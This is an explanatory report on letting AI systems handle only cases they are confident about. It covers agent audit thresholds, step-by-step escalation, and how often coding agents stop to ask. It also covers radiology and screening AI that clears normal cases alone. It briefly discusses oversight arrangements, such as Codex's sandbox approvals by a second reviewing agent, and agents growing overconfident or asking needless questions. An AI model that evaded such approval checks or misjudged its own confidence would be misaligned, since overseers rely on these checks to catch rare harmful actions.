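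Across all 16 systems, ranking quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 and was almost unrelated to accuracy (correlation −0.12). Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest ranking quality but was among the least accurate.

On the half of the cases that each system was most confident about, accuracy was between 74.5% and 83.7%, which is too low for demanding uses. A hospital that wanted even 90% accuracy on the cases it automated could not get it from any of these systems while automating half of them. Leaving out the less confident half cut the error rate by a factor of 1.7 at most, which is less than a quarter of a nine (one nine is a tenfold cut in errors).

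### Why most thresholds failed without a safety margin

For each target, Chatrath and colleagues looked for the threshold that sent the fewest cases to people. A threshold chosen for its past results may have done well partly by luck. The test on new cases was also strict, because a system passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target. A system whose true reliability exactly equalled the target would usually fail.

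They tried 31 targets for each of the 16 systems, 496 combinations in all. When they chose thresholds that just met the target on the first half of the cases, only 46% of the combinations passed on the second half. Many of the other 54% may also have met their targets, but without enough evidence to prove it. When they required five percentage points more than the target on the first half, 95% passed.

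GLM-5.2 failed at the 76% target even with the margin. Its estimated reliability on the new cases was 76.2%, but the lower limit was 72.5%. Better reviewers could not have made it pass, because people reviewed only 10.9% of the cases. It would have passed with a margin of 7.5 points, but people would have had to review 32.0% of the cases.

Because of the margin, Sonnet 5 and its reviewers reached an estimated 85.6%, almost ten points above the target, and people reviewed many cases that the target didn't require. A larger test set would narrow the confidence interval and allow a smaller margin. The 95% pass rate includes systems that passed by sending every case to people, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did at the 76% target. At the 85% target, every system needed people to review more than 90% of the cases.

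The confidence scores still saved some review work. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time and an operator picks cases for them at random. They would have to review about 48% of cases with either GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 5 to reach 81% accuracy, the target plus the margin. Using the models' stated confidence to pick cases reduced this to 39.2% for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

### Coarse confidence leaves few thresholds to choose from

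A threshold can separate two cases only if they have different confidence values. If an agent only ever states 80%, 90%, 95% or 100%, there are four ways to keep some of the cases, and each step from one threshold to the next adds or removes all the cases that share a confidence value.

The audited systems used between 5 and 36 different confidence values. The Gemini systems stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and an operator can only automate or escalate all of those cases together. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values, and none of the available thresholds met the target with the required margin, so every case went to people.

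Coarse values also explain why, in the table, people had to review almost twice as many of Qwen-3.7-Plus's cases as MiniMax-M3's, although the two models were equally accurate and Qwen had the better ranking. Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave a reliability of 87.4%, 11 points above the target. An operator could get a reliability between those of two thresholds by escalating a random part of a block, but those cases would be no more likely to be wrong than the rest of the block. Comparing systems at several targets is therefore more informative than comparing them at one. For example, people had to review 0.8% of Opus 5's cases for a target of 71%, 22.4% for 76% and 37.9% for 80%.

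### What the audit results depend on

Chatrath and colleagues had assumed that reviewers were right 90% of the time, so they repeated the calculation with other figures. Averaged over all systems and targets, people had to review 38.9% of cases if they never made a mistake, 53.0% if they were right 90% of the time and 76.3% if they were right 80% of the time. Sonnet 5's threshold for the 76% target would pass as long as reviewers were right on at least 67.7% of the cases they received, while GPT-5.6-Luna's would pass only if they were right on at least 89.0%.

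The results also depend on what counts as success. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent made a disqualifying mistake in how it reached its verdict, sometimes even though the verdict was right. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, ranking quality hardly changed, but the average share of cases for review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, the share rose from about 38% to 100% for the two Gemini Flash systems. The shares for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 moved closer together, to 46.9% and 41.6%.

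Chatrath and colleagues tried sending every indeterminate verdict to people and applying the threshold for stated confidence only to "yes" and "no" verdicts. This lowered the average share of cases sent for review from 53.0% to 48.9%, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time because an indeterminate verdict can be correct. On the test cases, indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, against 75.7% for the others, and the agents' confidence did not fall enough to reflect this. The rule could stop working if the mix of cases changed. But the result suggests that operators should check whether some types of answer are much less reliable than others before they rely on confidence alone.

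The newest systems in the study were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It did not include Claude Opus 5.5, the Claude Fable models, or any model from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 series. Gemini 4 Carbon is good at declining questions it would get wrong, and that skill might carry over to audits like these, but the study did not test this.

### Escalation partway through a task

An audit is convenient to automate because the agent's work has no effect until the audit is finished. In other work, the agent may send an email or delete a file before the final check, so it must stop before any irreversible step.

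*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the next action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds its spending limit. The agent therefore escalates every irreversible action, however confident it is. This is sensible when an error would be very harmful, since even slight overconfidence can then do a lot of damage.

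Applying a confidence threshold at every step causes a different problem. If an agent has a probability q of escalating at each of n steps, and the steps are independent, then:

**Share of tasks interrupted at least once = 1 − (1 − q)^n.**

An agent with a 5% chance of escalating at each step interrupts 64% of 20-step tasks. To interrupt only 10%, it would have to escalate at about one step in 190. Similarly, an agent that gets 99% of steps right makes at least one mistake in 18% of 20-step tasks, although it may notice and correct some of them. These calculations assume independent steps, but real steps are not independent. If most escalations come from a few difficult tasks, the agent will interrupt fewer tasks than calculated here.

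The operator can reduce interruptions by checking the agent's confidence only where a mistake would do lasting harm. Suppose an agent handles an insurance claim in 20 steps. The first 19 only read documents and draft text, and the last pays the customer. A single check before the payment, with a 5% chance of escalation, interrupts 5% of claims. But the confidence at that point has to reflect everything the agent has done, including a date it may have misread at step three. Models may be poor at this, since the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on Barkan and colleagues' software tasks.

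A late check also wastes effort when the agent was never going to succeed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reports that almost all systems that pass work from a small model to a larger one decide whether to do so before the small model starts or after it finishes. The paper proposes a way for the small model to hand over partway through its reasoning. Agents could hand work to people in the same way, though the person taking over would have to work out what the agent had already done.

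These arrangements are also harder to test, because researchers cannot tell from saved runs what an agent would have done after an interruption. Chatrath and colleagues left such tests to future work.

### A robot that asks for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, an early experiment with escalation at each step, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied robots given incomplete instructions. For example, a person might tell a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

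At each step, a language model lists four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the software keeps every option whose probability exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold with a conformal method, using about 400 examples with known answers. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose among them. This form of escalation takes the person little effort, since they only answer a short multiple-choice question and the robot does the rest.

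A task fails if any step goes wrong, so the guarantee has to cover the whole task. Ren and colleagues therefore scored each example task by its weakest step, the one at which the model gave the correct action the lowest probability. They set the threshold so that the correct action at that step would stay on the list in the required share of tasks. In those tasks, the correct action is on the list at every step, and a person who always chooses correctly can keep the robot on course.

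In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. The target was success in 75% of tasks. The robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, close to the 93% that the formula for independent steps predicts if each trial took three steps.

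The robot met its target, but it needed a person's help in nearly every task. A simpler method, which listed options until their probabilities added up to a set total, did worse because it asked for help at 72% of steps and in every trial but succeeded about as often. The design of the task caused much of the need for help, because no model could have known people's tastes without being told.

Ren and colleagues also tested different language models on a set of kitchen tasks without running the robot. GPT-3.5 asked for help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2, and both met the target for choosing the right plan. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, because a poor model asks for help more often. It assumes that people always answer correctly, that the model has an accurate description of the scene and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The language models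 in this study are several generations old, so their help rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would need help.

### How often coding agents stop to ask

Coding agents provide the best evidence from actual use, because they work in many steps and their developers can record each one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and the agent took around ten actions after each. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

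Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined when the agent stops. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
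| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Many of these stops happen because the user has information the agent lacks, such as which approach they prefer, what they meant by a vague request or what the password is, rather than because the user is more skilled. A more capable agent would still have to ask, so better models may reduce this kind of escalation less than they reduce escalation due to mistakes.

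The figures do not show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary, and that features of the product may have affected how often the agent asked. To measure how well the agent chose, researchers would also need to know how often it carried on when it should have stopped. Claude itself classified the reasons. People who use a coding agent may also differ from those who would use agents for other work.

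New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They relied less on approving each action and more on stepping in when they saw something going wrong, which works only if the user is watching and can undo the damage.

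The damage would usually be reversible. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such actions were spread evenly, about 15% of 20-step tasks would include at least one. Requiring approval only for those actions would interrupt far fewer tasks than having a 5% chance of escalating at every step. But nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo. An agent that handles payments or letters to patients would take irreversible actions more often.

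OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval based on a fixed boundary rather than its confidence. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and must ask before acting outside it. The request can go to a second AI agent, which approves low-risk actions so that the user doesn't have to. In a sample of OpenAI's own use from March 2026, this reviewing agent approved 99.1% of the requests it received. For most requests, the arrangement is therefore closer to a model cascade than to escalation to a person. Its safety depends on whether the reviewing agent recognises the rare action that a person would have refused.

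## Retrospective and silent studies of AI that picks out normal chest X-rays

Reading a chest X-ray produces a single report, so it avoids the problems that long tasks create for agents. It is also one of the few tasks where researchers have compared selective automation with professionals' decisions on tens of thousands of real cases. The AI reports the X-rays it is confident are normal, and radiologists report the rest. Most of the evidence comes from retrospective studies, in which researchers run the AI on past X-rays. In a silent trial, they run it on new X-rays as they arrive, but nobody uses its output to treat the patients.

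### Why normal X-rays suit the strategy

Chest X-rays make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). The UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. In the four main studies below, between 28% and about 53% of the chest X-rays were normal.

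A normal X-ray also needs only a standard report. AI systems that write free text can invent findings, a main worry in a 2025 debate among radiologists that Carey described in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* One speaker cited a study in which up to 20% of AI-written reports contained unsupported statements, and another gave the example of a hip replacement reported on a chest X-ray. An AI that can only issue the standard normal report can miss findings but cannot invent them.

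A single threshold controls the trade-off between workload and missed disease. One of the systems below scores each X-ray for 85 types of important finding. The vendor put these scores on a common scale and used the highest as the probability that the X-ray shows something important. The AI calls an X-ray normal only if this probability is below the threshold.

### Who decides what is normal

To count the AI's errors, researchers need a reference standard, a trusted judgment on each image. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), two chest radiologists labelled every X-ray without seeing the AI's output, and a third settled their disagreements. This takes too much expert time for very large studies, so they use the routine report a clinician wrote for each patient, and software classifies its text as normal or abnormal.

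Routine reports are a poor substitute for a panel. Clinicians write them to help the doctor who requested the X-ray, so they often leave out harmless findings. In Plesner and colleagues' study, the routine reports caught only 72.3% of the X-rays the panel judged abnormal. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* notes that 190 of the 299 misses involved only unremarkable findings. But the reports also missed about 40 of the 617 X-rays with critical findings, catching 93.5% of them.

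A report can also contain the same mistake as the AI. The AI missed only one critical finding in this study, a faint pneumonia that a CT scan soon revealed in a 44-year-old man with chest pain. *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, notes that the routine report had also described the X-ray as normal. If that report had been the reference, the AI's miss would have counted as a correct answer. The AI would also get no credit for spotting disease that the report had overlooked, so such a comparison can never show that the AI is more accurate than the report.

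Even a panel needs a definition of normal, and studies have used different ones. The 2023 study counted an X-ray as normal only if it showed nothing unusual, so an extra rib in a 61-year-old woman was treated as an abnormality that the AI had missed. The same group's next study listed harmless findings that an X-ray could show and still count as unremarkable. Nash and colleagues point out that "normal" may also mean something different for a young, healthy patient than for an elderly one with chronic lung disease. They want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition, and manufacturers to disclose the one they used.

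### The two Danish studies

The 2023 study tested ChestLink, which is made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit and certified in Europe to report normal X-rays on its own. The panel judged 429 of the 1,529 patients' X-rays to be normal and 1,100 abnormal. ChestLink classified 130 as normal, and the panel agreed on 120 of them. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, its coverage 8.5% and its negative predictive value 92.3%.

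Nine of the ten errors were unremarkable findings such as the extra rib, and the other was the pneumonia. If only the pneumonia counts as an error, the selective risk is 0.8%. But with one error in 130 cases, the true rate could be as high as 3.6% (at 95% confidence).

Plesner and colleagues warned against concluding that ChestLink reads X-rays better than radiologists do. It achieved its high sensitivity by also flagging 72% of the normal X-rays, while the routine reports flagged only 8%. A radiologist who flagged that many could probably match its sensitivity, but the reports would be of little use to other doctors.

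The second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), used X-rays from 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals, all taken in the first 12 days of January 2020. The panel judged 730 to be unremarkable and 1,231 remarkable. The researchers used a commercial AI for a purpose its maker had not intended, and tried several thresholds. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the share of unremarkable X-rays that the AI identified at each one. The last two columns follow from those figures:

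| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays identified | Coverage | Remarkable X-rays among those called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 9% | 1 of 180 (0.6%) |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 18% | 12 of 356 (3.4%) |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 21% | 25 of 410 (6.1%) |

Loosening the threshold so that sensitivity falls from 99.0% to 98.0% adds only 54 X-rays to the AI's share. About 13 of those are remarkable, so the AI is wrong on nearly a quarter of the added cases.

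The researchers set these thresholds using the same X-rays on which they measured the results, and the top row depends on a single missed X-ray, so performance on new patients could be worse. Louis Plesner, the lead author, said hospitals should test one of the thresholds prospectively before using it widely.

### Whether the AI's mistakes are worse

The routine reports in the 2024 study missed 158 of the remarkable X-rays, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers set the AI to the same sensitivity so that they could compare an equal number of misses from each. One chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or a report. A miss was critical if, for example, the radiologist would have phoned the patient's doctor at once.

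HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports that the AI's rate of critical misses was 2.2%, twice the radiologists' rate of 1.1%. For misses that were significant but not critical, the rates were 4.1% for the AI and 3.6% for radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Plesner thinks the AI probably had more critical misses because, unlike radiologists, it does not take the patient's situation into account.

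An AI that only matches radiologists' sensitivity would therefore be more dangerous than they are. A stricter threshold can make up for this. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that at sensitivities of 98% or more, the AI had fewer critical misses than the routine reports. It still made some that a radiologist had avoided. In a 67-year-old woman, the AI set to 98.0% sensitivity missed a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, while the radiologist had sent her for a CT scan. The AI flagged the tumour when set to 99.0%.

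### Two comparisons with British reports

Sonam Vadera and colleagues compared ChestLink with 82,761 routine reports from the UK. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, a preview of their conference talk, clinicians had called 37,048 of the X-rays normal, and ChestLink also called 9,821 of these normal (26.5%). In 426 cases (4.3%), ChestLink called an X-ray normal but the clinician had reported an abnormality. Fifteen of those disagreements (0.15%) were clinically significant.

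These figures are slightly inconsistent. The 26.5% is calculated as if the 9,821 X-rays were those that both ChestLink and the clinicians called normal, but the 4.3% is calculated as if they were all the X-rays ChestLink called normal, including the 426 disagreements. The rate of clinically significant misses is about 0.15% either way.

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial of another product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, at five UK National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 adult X-rays as normal. About 11,670 of these were also normal according to the routine reports, a negative predictive value of 94%, and about 750 were not.

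Experts then reviewed the disagreements. They excluded 412 because the software that classified the reports had labelled them wrongly, so more than half of the AI's apparent errors were probably not errors. Without those 412, the negative predictive value would be about 97%. Of the remaining 340 or so, 31 were clinically significant misses. Most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapped with other structures.

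The experts reviewed only cases where the AI and the report disagreed. The 31 therefore exclude any tumour that both missed, as happened with the pneumonia in Denmark.

### Choosing the denominator

Storey and colleagues report a clinically significant miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. But 50,661 of those X-rays would go to a radiologist, so the AI could not have missed anything on them by reporting alone. The 31 misses are 0.25%, or about one in 400, of the 12,422 X-rays the AI called normal. This is the selective risk, the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to let the AI report alone.

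At a selective risk of 0.25%, the AI has between two and three nines. A requirement of 99.9% would have allowed 12 significant misses, and the AI made 31, too many to blame on bad luck. Vadera and colleagues' 15 misses in about 10,000 are closer to the requirement, and chance could explain the excess. It is debatable whether 99.9% is the right requirement, since the routine reports in Denmark also fell well short of perfection. Storey and colleagues suggest moving the X-rays that the AI calls normal down the queue. A radiologist would still read them, so a miss would delay the reading instead of preventing it.

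Coverage has a similar ambiguity, because it can be a share of the normal X-rays or of all X-rays:

| Study | Normal share of all X-rays | Share of normal X-rays the AI identified | Share of all X-rays the AI called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, 2023 | 28% | 28% | 8.5% |
| The 2024 Danish study, at 98.0% sensitivity | 37% | 53% | 21% |
| Vadera and colleagues | 45% | 26.5% | 12% |
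| Storey and colleagues | 53% | 35% | 20% |

The figure in the last column determines how much work radiologists are spared. ChestLink identified about the same share of normal X-rays in Denmark and the UK, but its coverage was higher in the UK because more of the X-rays there counted as normal. In the Danish study, it could correctly report 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays, compared with 7.8% overall, because more of the outpatients' X-rays counted as normal. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, an AI identified half of the normal X-rays but reduced the workload by only 15%.

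A few published figures, including that 7.8% and the 18.5% that Storey and colleagues emphasise, count only the X-rays that the AI correctly called normal. True coverage also includes those it wrongly called normal, because in use nobody would know which of its reports were wrong. This raises the two figures to 8.5% and 19.7%.

The share of reading time saved is probably smaller than the share of X-rays the AI handles, since normal X-rays tend to be quick to read. For comparison, the debate that Carey describes included a trial of nearly 12,000 X-rays in which radiologists reviewed every case, checking reports drafted by an AI. The drafts cut the average reading time by 15%, from 189 seconds to 160.

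### Abstaining on one finding at a time

All of these systems either report a whole X-ray or pass it to a radiologist. A model can instead handle each possible finding separately, for example by ruling out a collapsed lung but leaving a possible pneumonia to the radiologist. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes such a model, which its developers published in *Scientific Reports*.

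The model estimates a probability p that each finding is present and computes the entropy, using the same formula as for semantic entropy but with only two groups, present and absent. Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when p is 50%. It falls to 0.33 when p is 90% or 10%, and to 0.06 when p is 99% or 1%, because a low p means high confidence that the finding is absent. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the model abstains on that finding. The developers tried one threshold for all findings and a separate one for each.

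The study tested the model on four findings in ChestX-ray14, a large public collection. At 70% coverage, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 7 to 9 percentage points, and balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) fell by 25% to 36%. These ranges imply that the remaining balanced error was between 12% and 27%, too high for the model to report findings alone. Abstaining also helped in tests across two other collections, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, so the gain did not depend on a single source of images.

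The 70% is a share of predictions, but radiologists read whole X-rays. If the model abstains on 30% of predictions for each of four findings, and the abstentions are independent, only 24% of X-rays have no abstentions. A radiologist would have to open the other 76%, and would probably look at the rest of the image while checking the uncertain finding. If the abstentions all fell on the same X-rays, the radiologist would have to open only 30%. An X-ray without any of the four findings may still show something else, so a system that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist has to check for many more findings.

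### Patients, doctors and later changes

A silent trial cannot show whether patients would do better or worse, because it does not affect their care. *LungIMPACT*, a randomised trial, tested a related use of AI in patients' actual care. It covered 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts, according to *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. For about half of the X-rays, an AI moved suspicious images forward for immediate review. NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that among the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days with the AI and 46 without it. The difference was not significant. Faster reports may achieve little if patients then wait for scans and appointments.

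The trial also followed patients long enough to reveal errors that a comparison of reports would miss. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 38 days when the AI and the radiologist both judged the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when both judged it normal. Some of the cancers in the second group may not have been visible on the X-ray, since X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers.

Doctors may also behave differently once they can see the AI's output. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a public clinic in Singapore that introduced an AI in January 2025. When the AI labels an X-ray normal, the clinic's doctors can act on that result before the radiologist's report arrives the next day, or ask for an early report if they are unsure. A silent trial cannot measure how often doctors elsewhere would ask a radiologist to check the AI's normal reports, and frequent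 requests would remove much of the saving.

A study of one software version over 12 days, or even 12 months, cannot show how accurate the AI will be after a hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients. Nash and colleagues propose random audits of the automated X-rays, but a small audit would reveal little about serious misses. If the hospitals in Storey and colleagues' trial had audited 3% of the X-rays that the AI called normal, they would have checked about 370 in a year and expected to find one clinically significant miss, or two if the AI's miss rate had doubled.

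### Radiologists' objections

One objection is that removing normal X-rays would leave radiologists with a harder, more tiring list and might erode their sense of what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues add that trainees need to see normal images too. They suggest more breaks, teaching lists, and mixing back in some of the X-rays the AI labelled normal, which would also provide the audit.

At the coverage these systems have reached, the change would be modest. In Storey and colleagues' trial, about 53% of all X-rays were normal according to the routine reports, compared with 43% of the X-rays the AI would have left to radiologists. The objection would be stronger if future systems could identify most normal X-rays.

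Another objection is that reporting an X-ray involves more than describing the image. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. An AI that sees only the image cannot advise this. In the debate, Saurabh Jha, a chest radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that an X-ray is just a data point, like a white blood cell count, which laboratories report without a pathologist checking each one. That answers the objection only if the doctor who requested the X-ray knows that a normal result doesn't rule out cancer. Nash and colleagues' proposed workflow would also let that doctor ask for a radiologist's opinion.

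Jha's opponent, Warren Gefter, said that current AI was not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to interpret chest X-rays entirely alone, and that adequate methods for detecting drift did not exist. But he accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks such as identifying normal X-rays, and supported letting it read the cases it is confident about while radiologists read the rest. He and Jha disagreed mainly about AI that would report every kind of chest X-ray.

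Better accuracy figures do less to settle who is responsible for mistakes. Suppliers' instructions usually make the health professional who uses the AI responsible for the decision, which makes little sense if no professional has seen the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital. Nash and colleagues want clear rules before hospitals adopt such systems, and they note that UK regulations currently require a person to sign every report. Patients may also object. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously.

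## Trials and licences for medical AI that reports some cases alone

The US and the EU have already licensed machines to close some medical cases alone. The first licence dates from 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a computer to clear a share of cervical smear tests. The table lists that system and three later ones:

| System | Licence | What it may decide alone | What it must pass on |
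|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPap, for cervical smears | US, 1998 | That a slide needs no human reading, for up to 25% of slides | All other slides, and every slide the laboratory considers high-risk |
| IDx-DR, for photographs of the retina | US, 2018 | That a person with diabetes has no more than mild eye disease | Patients with signs of worse disease, and those whose photographs are too poor |
| ChestLink, for chest X-rays | EU, 2022 | That an X-ray is normal | Every X-ray with a possible abnormality |
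| Vara, for screening mammograms | EU, 2026 | That an examination is clearly normal | Every other examination, to at least one radiologist |

### Smear tests

In a smear test, a technician searches a slide of cervical cells for changes that could lead to cancer. AutoPap, made by the American company NeoPath, scanned each slide through a video microscope and ranked the slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. The terms of the FDA's approval, reproduced in Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allowed AutoPap to clear up to a quarter of the slides and required it to pick out at least 15%, those with the highest risk, for a second manual review.

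Laboratories could not use the machine on slides they considered high-risk. According to Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*, these included slides from women with an earlier abnormal result, an HIV infection or bleeding that worried their doctor. A person read those slides even if the machine would have rated them normal.

Citeline's *In Brief* reports that the FDA's advisers rejected NeoPath's first application for this approval in 1996. The company succeeded on its second attempt, with new data on about 31,500 slides. In a study of 25,000 smears, AutoPap helped laboratories catch 33% more abnormalities than standard practice did. AutoPap and the technicians achieved that gain together, and much of it may have come from pointing technicians to the riskiest slides. The figure does not measure how much disease was on the slides that nobody would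 read.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a randomised trial in Greater Manchester, came closer to measuring this. For 48,271 of its 72,837 women, laboratory staff read the slide in the usual way and also with one of two automated systems, and the worse of the two results determined the woman's care. One of the systems, FocalPoint, could clear slides alone, as AutoPap did. Staff read those slides anyway, so the trial could count the disease that FocalPoint would have missed.

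The trial's main purpose was to test assisted reading, in which the machine picks out parts of a slide and a person looks only at those. Staff read 60% to 80% more slides a day this way, but found 8% fewer cases of CIN2+, meaning cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat. Reviewers re-examined 61 of the missed cases and found that in 46, the machine had shown the abnormal cells but the person had not recognised them. Kitchener and colleagues advised against adopting assisted reading.

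FocalPoint did much better on the slides it handled alone. It cleared 22% of slides, and those contained only 3.1% of the CIN2+ cases that the trial detected. The results were best for routine screening samples, as opposed to samples taken for other reasons, such as following up an earlier abnormality:

| Samples | Slides FocalPoint cleared | CIN2+ cases among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
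| Routine | 3,740 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Other | 829 | 8 | 0.97% |
| All | 4,569 | 10 | 0.22% |

The counts are small, but chance is unlikely to explain an 18-fold difference. CIN2+ was only about twice as common in the other samples overall, so FocalPoint's confidence was also less reliable on those samples. This supports the rule in AutoPap's licence that required people to read high-risk slides, however the machine ranked them.

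The true rates may be higher, because most women whose slides looked normal to both the machine and the reader had no further examination. Ordinary reading also missed 47 of the 707 cases of CIN2+ detected in this part of the trial. Laboratories commonly give negative slides a rapid second look, but that would not have caught the four most serious cases among the slides FocalPoint cleared. Kitchener and colleagues concluded that letting the machine clear slides was very reliable and would save staff time.

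### Photographs of the retina

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best when doctors find the damage early. Fewer than half of patients have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR moves the examination to the primary care clinic, where a staff member takes four photographs of the patient's retinas. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs are good enough. If they are not, the staff member retakes them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. A second algorithm then looks for signs of disease. Patients with more than mild disease go to an eye specialist, and the others need only their next yearly check.

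Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on 900 people at ten clinics. For comparison, experts at a reading centre graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, exceeding the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

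According to the published counts, IDx-DR cleared 581 of the 852 participants whom the experts graded, so its coverage, the share of cases it closed alone, was 68%. Of the people it cleared, 25 had more than mild disease, a selective risk of 4.3%. It referred another 238 people to a specialist, 65 of them unnecessarily, and gave no result for the remaining 33.

A selective risk of 4.3% is much higher than people usually accept from a machine working alone, but the missed cases were mostly milder ones. Judging by photographs alone, IDx-DR missed one of the 38 people whose sight was in danger. When scans of the retina's thickness were also counted, it missed four of 51. The realistic alternative was also poor, since many patients would have had no examination at all. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33% and 73%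 of cases by the same standard.

The 33 people for whom IDx-DR gave no result show why a system needs to check the quality of its input. Ten of them had more than mild disease, a slightly higher share than among everyone else. If it had cleared all 33 by default, its selective risk would have risen to 5.7%.

The trial also shows how much performance can fall outside the laboratory. An almost identical version of IDx-DR missed 3% of cases on a standard set of images, compared with 13% in the trial's clinics. Part of the difference comes from a stricter comparison, because the experts in the trial had images covering more than twice as much of the retina as the AI's images did. Clinic staff with four hours' training also took worse photographs than professionals do.

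Abràmoff and colleagues call IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. AutoPap was licensed to clear slides 20 years earlier, but it sorted work inside a laboratory supervised by a specialist. IDx-DR gives its result directly to a clinic that may have no eye specialist.

### Chest X-rays and mammograms

ChestLink received its European certificate in 2022. Plesner and colleagues published their Danish comparison a year later, so the first hospitals to consider ChestLink could not use those results.

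Vara, a company in Berlin, received the first CE mark for AI that reports some mammograms alone. Screening mammograms check women who have no symptoms. Two radiologists usually read each one, although Vara estimates that around 97% are normal. Vara (2026) announced on 2 September that its AI may now report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must read each of the others, but the certificate does not require a second. It covers only organised screening programmes, so it excludes women who see a doctor about a lump or another symptom (The Next Web, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*).

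A year earlier, in October 2025, Vara had received a certificate for its AI to act as an independent second reader (Vara, 2025). This was an intermediate stage in which one human still read every examination.

### What PRAIM tested

Vara describes the PRAIM study as an important part of the evidence for its new certificate. The study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Co-author Stefan Bunk is Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer.

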